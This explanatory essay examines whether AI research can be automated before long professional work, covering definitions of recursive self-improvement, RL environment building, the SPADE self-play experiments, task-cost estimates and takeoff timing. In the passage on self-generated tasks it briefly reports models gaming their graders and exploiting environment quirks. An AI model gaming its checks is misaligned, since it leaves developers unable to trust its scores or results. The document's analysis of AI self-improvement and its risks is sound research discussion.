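# Is recursive self-improvement easier for AI than long professional work, and what would that mean for the timing of takeoff?

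## What is being compared, and the argument in outline

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do work that makes later AI systems better at that same work. The idea dates from the 1960s, but it became a practical matter in 2025 and 2026, when AI companies began handing large parts of their own engineering to their models. Forecasters now disagree about whether AI systems will learn to run and improve their own training before they learn to do most long professional work. Long professional work here means paid work that lasts weeks or more, with shifting goals, unwritten context and success that is slow or hard to score. If AI systems learn to improve their own training well before they can do most of this work, AI progress could accelerate sharply while most people still hold jobs that no machine can do.

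Current AI systems have very uneven abilities, so they could find AI development easier than long professional work even though it looks like one of the harder jobs there are. The podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports that an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar award. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, reports that by May 2026 the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Yet Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot be his video editor. Someone who edits a show for a month learns what the host likes, remembers last week's complaints and notices when an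 instruction no longer fits. Patel thinks current systems are still worse than people at almost everything, and that the exceptions are mostly tasks where a computer can check the result.

### How a model is made

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, used to predict what comes next in a text. Companies set the weights in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data. A program compares the model's prediction for each fragment with the actual fragment, then adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Researchers track the prediction error, called the loss, on text held back from training.

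Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts a task, usually many times, a scoring rule rates the attempts, and training makes the behaviour in the successful ones more likely. When a program can do the scoring, for instance by running tests on code or comparing a final answer with the known one, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is sceptical about most current claims about self-improvement but credits RLVR with a number of the past year's gains, particularly in coding and mathematics.

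Reinforcement learning also needs an RL environment, a simulated task with tools and a scoring rule, for the model to practise in. The blog post *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) gives the example of a cross-border leveraged buyout, in which an investor buys a foreign company largely with borrowed money. A data company hires someone who does such deals for a living to design a mock workplace with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. AI companies buy thousands of environments like this for their models to practise in. The scarce input is the expert who knows what a sound deal looks like.

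People still do a good deal of the work around these stages. Anthropic splits this work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, deciding what to try next). Much of both is routine AI research, meaning data preparation, task building, training runs and debugging that the companies already know how to do. The rest depends on research taste, the judgment of which questions are worth pursuing and what the results mean. Anthropic says that Claude already matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when it has to choose the goal.

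### Time horizons and takeoff

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, popularised the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Anthropic's summary of the trend puts Claude Opus 3 at about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 at an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 at twelve hours a year after that. If the trend held, the time horizon would reach weeks in 2027.

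These are software tasks, which somebody specified in advance and can mark as passed or failed. In most jobs, nobody writes the tasks down beforehand, and often nobody marks them afterwards. A model with a one-month horizon could therefore do a month's worth of well-specified programming and still do badly in an ordinary job, so month-long jobs may not follow shortly after.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability in key tasks to far beyond it. Some writers time it by world economic output, and others by the abilities of the AI systems themselves. Under Paul Christiano's 2018 definition (one of more than two dozen in Cunningham's 2026 survey, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*), takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. The two measures could give very different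 results here, because a laboratory might go from human-level to far superhuman research ability within months while output everywhere else hardly moved. That would be a fast takeoff measured by AI abilities, but under Christiano's definition takeoff would not yet have started.

### Three things called recursive self-improvement

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, set out the core idea in 1965. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. His machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity before it designs its successors, a requirement dropped by the forecasters of 2026 who expect AI research to be automated first.

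The phrase itself came later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, popularised it and plausibly coined it, according to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In Yudkowsky (2008), *Hard takeoff*, it refers to an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms. He compared this with money in bonds. An investor who spends the interest gains a fixed amount each year, so total returns after time *t* are *y = mt*. An investor who buys more bonds with the interest has *dy/dt = my*, and the total grows exponentially. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI either to peter out quickly or to "go FOOM", his term for an extremely rapid run-up, because anything in between would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. (The bond equation on its own gives growth at a constant percentage rate. For the rate itself to rise,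 the feedback has to be stronger than that.)

One commenter under the post raised an objection that still seems reasonable. A working AI's code would probably be small and already well optimised, and its mind would consist mostly of learned numbers that are very hard to reorganise, so it might be able to build a better successor but not improve itself. Another commenter replied that if an AI can write a better AI, it doesn't matter whether it rewrites itself or builds a new one. Current usage mostly follows the reply. A forum post titled *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* distinguishes an "easy" version, in which AI researchers replace human ones and develop other, better AIs, from a "hard" version, in which an AI re-engineers itself while keeping its memories and goals. Nearly all of the present dispute concerns the easy version.

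Even within the easy version, people mean at least three things. Two researchers at METR sorted the usages in a short note:

- **Any feedback from AI to AI progress.** They place Patel and Elon Musk here. AI has met this standard for years.
- **Full automation of AI research.** Anthropic's essay, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help, and adds that no such system exists yet.
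- **Acceleration.** Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, applies the term only when the feedback makes growth faster than exponential.

Cunningham and colleagues define the third idea more precisely as self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. They distinguish this from an "intelligence explosion" in the strict sense, where capabilities reach infinity in finite time. The forecasts discussed here do not require an explosion in that strict sense.

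None of the stronger senses follows from a weaker one. Full automation does not guarantee acceleration, a point on which Cunningham and colleagues disagree with Good. If each new idea is harder to find than the last, progress could slow even in a laboratory staffed entirely by AIs. Acceleration also does not require full automation. The definition holds human labour fixed, but not necessarily at zero, so a few dozen people could go on choosing the research directions while the pace of progress rose every year.

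Some apparent disagreements shrink once we separate the senses of "recursive self-improvement". In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, Lambert argues that self-improvement is real but does not lead to fast takeoff. This is a contradiction only if the definition of self-improvement includes acceleration. Clark later made a similar distinction between a "maximalist" version, in which an AI designs its own successor, and a "prosaic" one, in which the AI companies' productivity compounds. The term is most useful in its broad sense, with separate names for full automation and self-sustaining acceleration.

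### Four meanings of "easier"

Saying that AI research is easier for AI than long professional work could mean that AI will be able to do the research earlier, that the research needs less general ability (competence across many kinds of problem), that it needs less hard-to-get data, or that it tolerates more errors along the way. These often go together, and it's easy to switch between them in mid-argument, but each can occur without the others.

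When an AI ability arrives depends partly on who is paying for it. If enough AI companies buy that buyout environment, their models may learn to structure cross-border deals before they learn to draw up a school timetable, even though expertise in such deals is much scarcer and the data harder to get.

Sorting a small firm's invoices doesn't take a very broad range of abilities, but the rules for unusual cases may exist only in the bookkeeper's memory, in which case an AI can't learn them from public text. Patel's example of a video game that is new to the player is roughly the reverse. Data is barely a problem because the game provides its own score, but he thinks the ability to master something unfamiliar quickly is one of the main ways people still differ from current AIs.

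Tolerance for errors is a separate factor. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) describes systems that have fairly poor judgment and make dumb mistakes, yet complete very large programming projects because they can check the result and keep iterating. So length alone isn't the obstacle. A bank transfer, by contrast, takes almost no skill and no rare data, but one wrong digit may be impossible to reverse.

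Only the first meaning bears directly on the timing of takeoff, because it is about dates. The other three are possible reasons to expect a particular date. Showing that AI research tolerates errors well gives a reason to expect its early automation, but doesn't show that it will happen early. Objections on these grounds are inconclusive too. AI research might need a lot of general ability and still be automated first, because the companies that build AI want that automation most and can test every attempt in-house.

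### The argument in five premises

Put together from its various advocates, the argument runs as follows.

1. **Improving AI reduces to a known procedure.** A company pretrains a model, builds tasks, runs reinforcement learning, fixes what breaks and starts again, with no new invention needed in each round. Anthropic describes most progress between the rare big ideas in much these terms. Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, puts most of the weight on this premise.

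2. **The results are cheap to score.** Researchers can read off the loss on held-back text, time a program or count solved problems. Patel, whose version depends mainly on this premise, calls such measures verifiable proxies: cheap, automatic stand-ins for the result one really wants. Anthropic runs a small example with every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible without failing the correctness checks, so it rewrites, runs, times and repeats. The average speedup went from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026; a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. (Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how much slack the starting code contains, and that it is no measure of real training speed.)

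3. **Long professional work has neither feature.** No standard recipe turns a novice into a good video editor or a good manager for one particular employer, and nobody can score ten thousand attempts at a month of either job overnight.

4. **The loop is strong enough to accelerate progress.** Better models have to speed up the next round of research by more than the growing difficulty of that research slows it down.

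5. **The improved systems then acquire professional skills.** Patel expects automated research to compress as much progress as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6 into a single year, and to produce systems that are generally capable in the way people are.

People who accept "the argument" may be accepting quite different conclusions, and these need different premises:

| Conclusion | Premises needed |
|---|---|
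| AI systems take over AI research before most long professional work | 1, 2, 3 |
| AI progress undergoes self-sustaining acceleration | 1, 2, 4 |
| That acceleration begins while most jobs remain unautomated | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| AI overtakes people across professional work soon afterwards | 1, 2, 4, 5 |

Premises 1 and 2 appear in every row because they are this argument's reasons for thinking that AI can do the research at all. AI could also become able to do it in other ways. For example, an AI with excellent research taste might invent wholly new methods, in which case premise 4 could hold even if premise 1 were false.

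The last row omits premise 3, although much of the debate is about it, because a takeoff could still happen if professional work turned out to be just as trainable as AI research. Premise 3 affects how much warning people would get. If it holds, the acceleration starts inside a few companies while employment statistics look normal, so anyone watching the labour market for a signal will see it late. If it is false, offices automate at about the same time as laboratories, or before them.

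The type of takeoff depends on premise 5. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which are useful for improving algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. The loop can run if only the narrow capabilities feed back into AI research. If premises 1 to 4 hold and premise 5 fails, AI systems will keep getting better at optimising training, and probably at much of mathematics and programming, but will improve far less in other areas. Patel's forecast of AIs at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 depends on premise 5 as much as on any of the others.

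Premises 3 and 5 are also in tension. If professional work is hard to train for because it has no recipe and no easy way to score results, then an AI that has become excellent at following recipes and raising scores may still lack what professional work requires. Anyone who holds both premises needs to explain how the AI gets from one to the other. Perhaps the improved systems learn far more from each example, as people do, or become good enough at building RL environments to make one for every job.

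## Can AI improvement be reduced to a fixed training procedure?

Nesov's case for premise 1 starts from the building of RL environments. In a March 2026 comment under the forum post *Sparks of RSI?*, he argued that the most plausible near-term path to recursive self-improvement runs through the automation of routine AI research. His reason is that this work can use RLVR, which he considers the only current method that gives language models a wide variety of deep skills. The post was about agents that refine their own working methods during long runs. Nesov doubts that such refinements could teach a model good chess, or make it fluent in an area of mathematics that it had never trained on. An AI that could run RLVR on the next model could teach it both. (His median date for artificial general intelligence was still 2032–2033.)

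Nesov calls this work the plumbing, and it includes repairing training runs that break. In one case Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that caused the crashes, and confirmed a fix in about two hours, which would normally have taken a person two or three days.

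Nesov had sketched the idea in 2025, soon after the first reasoning models came out. He suggested that a model competent enough to tinker with training might fix its remaining gaps by generating datasets and running some reinforcement learning whenever it got stuck on a particular problem. Another commenter saw no strong reason to expect this. Nesov replied that he was arguing such a bootstrap was possible, not forecasting it.

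### From a confusion to a harder task

Nesov gives the example of working through a textbook and noticing confusions one can't yet resolve. He thinks an AI could turn these into RLVR tasks. Suppose the book is about orbital mechanics, and a model keeps miscalculating how long a spacecraft takes to move between two orbits. It can write a task to calculate the travel time, and a short program that finds the answer by simulating the flight second by second. During training, the model has to find the answer without the simulator.

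The model then attempts the task, say 16 times. Under a common training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), each attempt receives a reward *r*, and a program compares it with the rest of the group:

*advantage = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group*

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and score 1, and the others score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and these numbers set how strongly training reinforces or discourages each attempt. If all 16 fail, or all 16 succeed, the scores don't differ and the model has nothing to learn from. So the loop needs a steady supply of tasks that the model solves only some of the time.

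After enough of these tasks, the model can calculate transfers reliably and starts to understand the next chapter, on using a planet's gravity to change course. It can now formulate tasks about that chapter, which it couldn't have done before. Nesov expects lessons to progress from the familiar to the expert in this way, without anyone setting their order. He thinks deciding what to learn next is a general skill, which adapts to a subject as the learner comes to understand it.

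### Posing a task without being able to solve it

The loop would stall if a model could only set tasks that it already solved every time. Nesov argues that choosing and formulating a puzzle takes less expertise than solving it, so each round of training extends what the model can solve, "step by step, but potentially indefinitely".

Posing a problem is often easier than solving it because checking an answer is easier than finding one. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. Similarly, a team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works. Sometimes the setter knows the answer because it made the problem. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes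 a system called SSR, in which a single model alternates between inserting bugs into software and fixing them. Breaking a working program takes little skill, and the original version proves that a fix exists. The orbital simulator is a third case, because it replaces insight with brute-force calculation.

All these cases need a check that the model can't exploit. The research group Epoch AI reports that models game their graders, that preventing this requires extensive rework of environments and tasks, and that quality is hard to maintain as the number of tasks grows. A flawed check probably does more harm in a loop than in a single training run, because the model that learned to exploit it then writes the next tasks.

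The setter also needs evidence that each task has a solution. In *Endless Terminals*, Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline that produces practice tasks for command-line work with no human annotation. It generates a task description, builds and tests a small simulated computer, writes the tests for completion, and keeps only the tasks that OpenAI's o3 can solve. The pipeline produced 3,255 tasks, in areas such as log management and database operations. The filter removes broken tasks, but it also removes sound ones that are too hard for o3. That does no harm when the model being trained is weaker than o3. A company training its best model has no stronger solver, so it needs some other evidence that a task is possible.

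### A substitute for better learning

Current AIs mostly lack continual learning (lasting learning from experience after deployment) and high sample efficiency (learning a lot from little data or experience). Many people expect that both will require new algorithms, but Nesov thinks routine work might be enough. If copies of a model can record the puzzles they meet in their work, turn them into RL environments and debug the training that follows, the next version of the model will learn from the last one's experience. The company will then get much of the benefit of continual learning without anyone having invented an algorithm for it.

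He compares such AIs to the human computers of the 17th century, who did calculations by hand that a better method could later do far more efficiently. The AIs would be using laborious training to do what a better algorithm might do within the model. This is wasteful, but AI labour is easy to scale up, and learning from experience inefficiently is much better than not learning from it at all.

The argument about sample efficiency depends on what counts as a sample. RLVR uses a great many attempts, but these take only computation, and a company can generate as many as it will pay for from a single task definition. Task definitions are scarce. Nesov considers RLVR already sample-efficient relative to the data that define the tasks.

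The substitution looks most convincing for lessons the AI can test. After a failed database migration, for example, it can check whether its solution works, but it has no such check when a client seemed unhappy with a report.

Nesov expects all this to happen first inside AI companies, while they are training their next model. Doing the same for deployed copies would be much harder, and he expects the continual learning that companies might soon release to be no stronger than the learning models already do from the text in their context window.

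### What a billion tasks would cost

Nesov estimates how many tasks such a procedure could use. One gigawatt of AI computing costs about $12 billion a year, or about $3 billion for three months. He assumes that a large model generates a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for about $10, so $3 billion buys 300 trillion tokens.

If an attempt at a task runs to 20,000 tokens and the model makes 16 attempts, each task uses 320,000 tokens and costs $3.20. Dividing 300 trillion by 320,000 gives about 940 million tasks, which Nesov rounds to a billion. Longer attempts reduce the number in proportion:

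| Tokens per attempt | Tokens per task (16 attempts) | Computing cost per task | Tasks in three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 320,000 | $3.20 | about 940 million |
| 200,000 | 3.2 million | $32 | about 94 million |
| 2 million | 32 million | $320 | about 9 million |

Nine million long tasks, spread evenly over a thousand occupations, would give each occupation about nine thousand, compared with almost a million of the short tasks. Long professional work would be expensive to train on even if somebody solved the problem of scoring it.

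People could not write a billion tasks by hand. In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimated that $1 billion would buy 100,000 environments at $10,000 each, or 10 million at $100 each, about the price of an hour of a decent software engineer's time. At $100 each, a billion environments would cost $100 billion, more than thirty times as much as the computing. Greenblatt points out that one piece of work often yields a batch of similar environments, so the real difference is smaller. For short tasks, then, human labour is by far the larger expense, and automating it would remove the main limit. For attempts of 2 million tokens, the computing alone costs more than the engineer's hour, so cheaper task-writing would help less.

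Greenblatt guessed that the computing would cost $10 to $1,000 per hard software task, because he allowed for 100 to 1,000 attempts. At those prices, $3 billion covers 3 million to 300 million tasks, so Nesov's estimate of a billion is optimistic. It also leaves out the cost of writing tasks and discarding the bad ones. Nesov thinks a billion tasks would probably be useful, partly because a broader set chosen by a general method should make the models' abilities less uneven, but he doesn't say that companies have a use for that many today.

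### "Prosaic RSI" and the example of evolution

Nesov suggests that people might call the automation of task creation "prosaic RSI". (Clark uses "prosaic" differently, for a version in which AI companies' productivity compounds.) In Nesov's version, each round adds skills to the model while the learning algorithm stays the same, including the network's architecture, the rule that adjusts its weights, and the training objective. He contrasts this with true RSI, in which AIs develop fundamentally new ways of implementing cognition.

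One commenter pointed out that the prosaic kind could still make an AI superhuman at a wide variety of tasks. But apart from skills that carry over from earlier tasks, the procedure doesn't make the millionth task any easier to learn than the first. An AI that invented a better learning algorithm would make every later task easier to learn.

Nesov has argued both for and against the view that the prosaic loop leads to the other kind. In one comment, he expects AIs that no longer depend on human thinking to produce something like a scientific literature, only much faster, and expects the inventions in it to remove the remaining obstacles. In another, he suspects that AIs made this way would not bring superhuman AI much closer. They might find the easy algorithmic improvements in months instead of years and then run out, because going further may take skills that they can't easily train into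 themselves. People haven't had much success training those skills with RLVR either. If the second view is right, premise 1 could be true while premise 4, that the loop is strong enough to accelerate progress, is false.

Nesov uses a comparison with evolution to argue that a fairly unintelligent loop can work at all. Evolution produced human minds without having a mind, so a process doesn't need human-level intelligence to reach that level and go beyond it. The only questions are whether the process is feasible and how fast it is. Evolution is far too slow to imitate on today's computers, but a process that shuffles language models, tasks and training runs might be much faster, even if none of the models has the abilities the process is meant to produce.

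One objection in the same exchange is that human level may be special. Chimpanzees are useless at improving minds faster than evolution does, and humans are very good at it, so something important seems to lie between them. Nesov replies that language models may already have crossed that boundary, since they can talk and solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which no chimpanzee can do. He adds that a human cut off from culture and civilisation would get no closer to superintelligence than a chimpanzee would.

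The comparison with evolution does show that the designer in such a loop can be much less capable than its product. We can't infer much about speed from it, since evolution took billions of years. Evolution also always had an external test, because animals don't set the conditions of their own survival. A model that writes its own tasks and checks has no such test unless someone provides one, and this has been the main difficulty in practice.

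### What happens when models write their own tasks

Researchers have built small versions of the loop. In Absolute Zero, one model proposes the tasks that should teach it the most and then learns by solving them, without any human-written tasks. R-Zero divides this work between a "challenger" and a "solver" that start from the same base model. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a July 2026 survey, concludes that this kind of self-play works very well where a program can check the answers, for example in formal theorem proving and hard mathematics problems.

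The most detailed test is by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*. One model plays two roles. As designer it writes a complete small game in code, with rules, changing states and a scoring rule, plus a hint that helps with the game but doesn't reveal the answer. As player it attempts the game with and without the hint. The designer's reward depends partly on the gap:

*regret = average score with the hint − average score without it*

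A large gap means that the game is solvable but the player can't yet win it without the hint. In one game the player averaged 0 without the hint and 1.00 with it. If the player does well both with and without the hint, it has already mastered the game, and if it fails both times, the game is too hard or broken. A large gap therefore gives the designer the evidence of solvability that *Endless Terminals* had to get from o3. A second part of the reward favours games that the player wins between 40% and 60% of the time. The designer and the player use the same weights, so training either one changes the other.

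The largest model in the experiment had 30 billion weights, which is small by the standards of 2026. Its average over eight tests of mathematics, science, code and reasoning puzzles rose from 50.2 to 58.3, although it had practised only on its own games. The same model reached 53.0 when trained on a fixed set of environments made by people, and also when trained on a fixed set written by GPT-5.5, a much stronger model. In this experiment, a weak designer that adapted to its student was therefore more useful than a strong one that didn't. Early in the run, a quarter of the designer's physics games included the governing formula in the opening text, but by the end only 5% did.

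SPADE, a small-scale example of prosaic RSI, shows that a model can formulate tasks, learn from them and then formulate harder ones, with gains that carry over to other subjects. But the loop relied heavily on outside input. The designer drew on 15,000 human-written documents about mathematics and science. When Liu and colleagues removed these, a measure of the variety of the games fell from 0.68 to 0.04, and at one point the model wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. People also chose the six categories of skill that the games were to cover. With only two categories, the final average was 53.7, so more than half of the gain came from breadth that humans had specified. The learning algorithm was GRPO throughout, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation.

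SPADE's token use also affects Nesov's calculation. The player attempts each game 80 times, including attempts with hints, and even late in training only about a third of the games were at a useful difficulty. At 20,000 tokens per attempt, 300 trillion tokens would cover about 190 million tasks, of which perhaps 60 million would teach the model much. A whole SPADE run uses about 2,400 games, so nobody has shown that the method still works at anything like that scale.

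Other groups have found the same narrowing. According to *R-Diverse* (2026), self-play training often collapses after early gains, partly because tasks that look different exercise the same skill. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) traces the problem to a difference between language and games such as Go. The rules of Go fix the legal moves and the objective, so two copies of a program are still playing Go however long they play each other. Language has no such rules, so a model rewarded for posing difficult problems settles early on a few templates that the solver reliably fails.

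The problem is worse when the model also grades its own answers. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) describes earlier work on "self-consistent illusions", in which a model that supervises itself converges on confidently wrong solutions and can't detect the mistake. More computing doesn't help, because the error compounds with each round.

Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a September survey with the same main title as the July one, finds that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but that existing studies don't yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. This is unsurprising, because academic experiments with small models and short runs could not have established it. The experiments do refute the simplest version of the fixed procedure, in which a model left alone with a computer teaches itself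 everything. A version with a constant supply of outside material could still work, and AI companies have plenty of such material, including records of what their deployed models did and where they failed.

### Is teaching one skill or many?

The LessWrong commenter faul_sname accepts that setting up an RL environment is a narrow skill for someone who already has deep expertise in the subject, but doubts that anyone can do it without that expertise, except in the few subjects with a simple and complete measure of success. A major crux for faul_sname is whether an AI can build a curriculum for a subject in which neither it nor its teacher has much experience.

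Some debugging is the same for every task, such as noticing that a training run has become unstable or choosing sensible settings. But somebody also has to notice when the student has learned a trick that scores well only because of a quirk in the environment. For example, the designer has to know about negotiation to see that a simulated negotiation rewards something no real counterpart would accept.

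Nesov replied with the example of a textbook. The designer needs enough understanding to pose the next puzzle, and training on that puzzle provides the understanding needed to pose the one after, so expertise can grow with the curriculum. This answers the worry about starting without expertise, if each step is reliably checked. It answers the worry about quirks less well, because an AI that has learned a wrong lesson will use it to judge the next one.

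Some of the 2026 evidence favours Nesov. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) describes a model trained to draw lessons from a few attempts at household chores in a text simulation and at levels of a dungeon game. The model also improved performance on types of task it hadn't met in training, and in some cases in substantially different environments. So drawing the right lesson from experience is at least partly a transferable skill. But both settings have clear goals and built-in success conditions, so the results don't show whether the skill extends to the kind of unfamiliar professional subject faul_sname has in mind.

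SPADE's results with office-style tools are more favourable to faul_sname. When the designer wrote environments with a simulated database and a set of tools, the 30-billion-weight model gained 13.9 points on the benchmark whose tasks most resembled them, but only 3.6 on a benchmark of customer service in retail, air travel and telecoms. The gains roughly tracked how similar the benchmark tasks were in structure to the training tasks.

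In the end faul_sname found Nesov's picture plausible but drew different conclusions from it. If AIs remain much less sample-efficient than people, faul_sname argued, computing power limits how many skills a company can train. The first AI to acquire a skill is expensive to make, but later ones can delegate to it. AI capabilities would still explode, but across many specialists rather than in one agent. As faul_sname put it, frontier models "can get good at any skill you care to name", but not at every skill. The arithmetic for long tasks supports this, since nine million tasks is plenty for any one profession but not many for all of them together.

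### How much of the work RLVR does

Nesov thinks models get a coherent picture of what people have already discovered from pretraining, and most of their cognitive ability from RLVR. TsviBT, another LessWrong writer, thinks RLVR contributes some of that ability but not most of it. If TsviBT is right, automating RLVR would automate less of what makes models capable than Nesov's view implies, and the rest might still need human ideas.

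Nesov concedes that RLVR produces uneven abilities. He suspects this is because people select the training tasks by hand, and that a large, automatically generated supply of tasks would make the abilities more even. Inventing a new concept might take many rounds of training, with the reasoning learned in each round used to write the tasks for the next. He also points out that RLVR brought even relatively small models to gold-medal standard on Olympiad problems, which he takes as a sign that it does more than draw out abilities the model already had.

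SPADE's gains were mostly in procedural puzzles, where scores rose 14 to 18 points in three of four categories, while competition mathematics rose by only about one point. This looks more like RLVR adding particular skills than improving reasoning in general. But the model already scored high in competition mathematics before RLVR, and every experiment of this kind starts with a pretrained model. That makes it hard to separate RLVR's contribution from pretraining's, so TsviBT's doubt is unresolved.

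### Would automated task-building speed progress up?

Greenblatt doubted that capabilities would jump once AIs could build good training environments for themselves, as some people expected in 2025. He agreed that better environments would matter, but thought the existing trend already included them. AI progress looks steady because it combines many advances, each of which feels enormous to the people working on it. He also saw no reason for a critical threshold. AIs can help people build mediocre environments before they can build good ones alone, so the effect should grow gradually. He did allow that AIs generating their own training environments could in principle make progress faster than exponential.

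Greenblatt's guess at the date now looks cautious. He thought that engineers took a few days to build a new class of high-quality environments, so an AI would need to succeed at 24-hour tasks 80% of the time to do the same. He expected that in about three years. By mid-2026, less than one year into that period, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more. This is close to Greenblatt's threshold, although METR's figure is for a 50% success rate. Anthropic also reports that the doubling time of the time horizon has fallen from about seven months to about four, but doesn't say how much of this came from environments that models built.

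The argument for a gradual effect has held up better. A loop that grows out of ordinary AI assistance causes no visible break in the trend when it begins, so the absence of a jump is weak evidence about whether the procedure works.

### The rest of the procedure

Routine AI research involves more than writing tasks. *AutoTrainess* (2026) reports that even powerful agents struggled to manage language-model training with only ordinary command-line tools. They could write the code but lacked engineers' accumulated experience of training. When the researchers built human best practice into the agents' tools, the agents could diagnose problems and improve models with less supervision. Sceptics can read this as proof that the agents depended on people, but it also supports premise 1, because know-how that people can write down once and give to every agent is very close to a recipe.

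AI companies have been handing the work of improving AI over to their systems in pieces. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, the company's systems can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Several of its teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell as coding agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team has stopped holding them. But more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. (Planning takes few words, so its share of the text understates its importance.) People are still part of the procedure, mostly to correct its course and choose its goals.

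Even the choice of what to change in a model may be partly trainable. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model with 27 billion weights to propose improvements to other language models. In real training runs on held-out tasks, its proposals beat those of OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, even when GPT-6-sol could consult 300 records of past experiments. The skill also carried over to a family of models not used in the training. The method needs tens of thousands of proposals, and testing each one can take a full training run. Lin and colleagues therefore had another language model predict each proposal's improvement from past experiments, and used the prediction as the reward.

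## Can progress in AI research be measured cheaply enough to train on?

According to premise 2, the results of most AI research are cheap to score and don't need the expensive testing that Lin and colleagues had to work around. If that is right, companies can train models to do research much as they trained them to do mathematics and programming. But if only a full-size training run gives a trustworthy score, a model will never get the thousands of attempts that reinforcement learning needs.

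Patel argued for this premise in November 2026, but he had doubted it three months earlier. In an August episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Ryan Greenblatt*, he took the sceptical side while Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, argued for recursive self-improvement. Patel changed his mind in large part because of mathematics.

### The analogy with mathematics

In 2023, language models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition, and in 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Millennium Prize solution followed in 2026. Patel expects similar progress in AI research, because in both fields a machine can check whether an attempt has worked.

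The philosopher Toby Ord points out that proof is only one part of mathematics, and that there is very little evidence that AI systems can ask powerful questions or open up profound new fields. Patel accepts this but notes that the systems solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and concludes that an AI that can't pose deep questions can still do a great deal where people have already posed them.

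He thinks this matters even more in AI research. Mathematicians value a conjecture largely for the understanding a proof might bring, and the invention of group theory was worth more than the answers to any number of puzzles about dots in the plane. AI companies mainly want to know which changes make training cheaper or models smarter, and they will adopt a change that nobody can explain. Patel adds that deep learning hasn't needed much new theory in the last 15 years. Settling thousands of small conjectures ("does this change to the optimiser help?") would therefore be far more valuable to an AI company than the equivalent would be to mathematicians.

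Patel's example is the transformer, the 2017 network design behind nearly all current language models. It relies on attention, which lets a network connect distant parts of a text directly instead of passing information along word by word. Many researchers had already identified attention as a way to handle longer texts and to spread training across many processors. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and friend of Patel's, thinks somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Patel thinks a lot of AI research is like this, and that someone persistent who knows several neighbouring fields could make many of the discoveries. Current AIs are very good at that kind of search.

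The delay may also have happened because researchers lacked the judgment to pick the right combination. It stands out in hindsight, but in 2015 it was one of a great many they could have tried. An AI would need less judgment if it could try every combination, which is feasible only if each trial takes little compute.

Greenblatt thinks AI research is in one way easier to train on than mathematics. It is often hard to tell whether a half-finished proof is close to working, but someone trying to reach a given loss twice as fast can see when they are halfway there. Improvements also tend to add up without interfering with each other, so a model can keep each small gain and look for the next.

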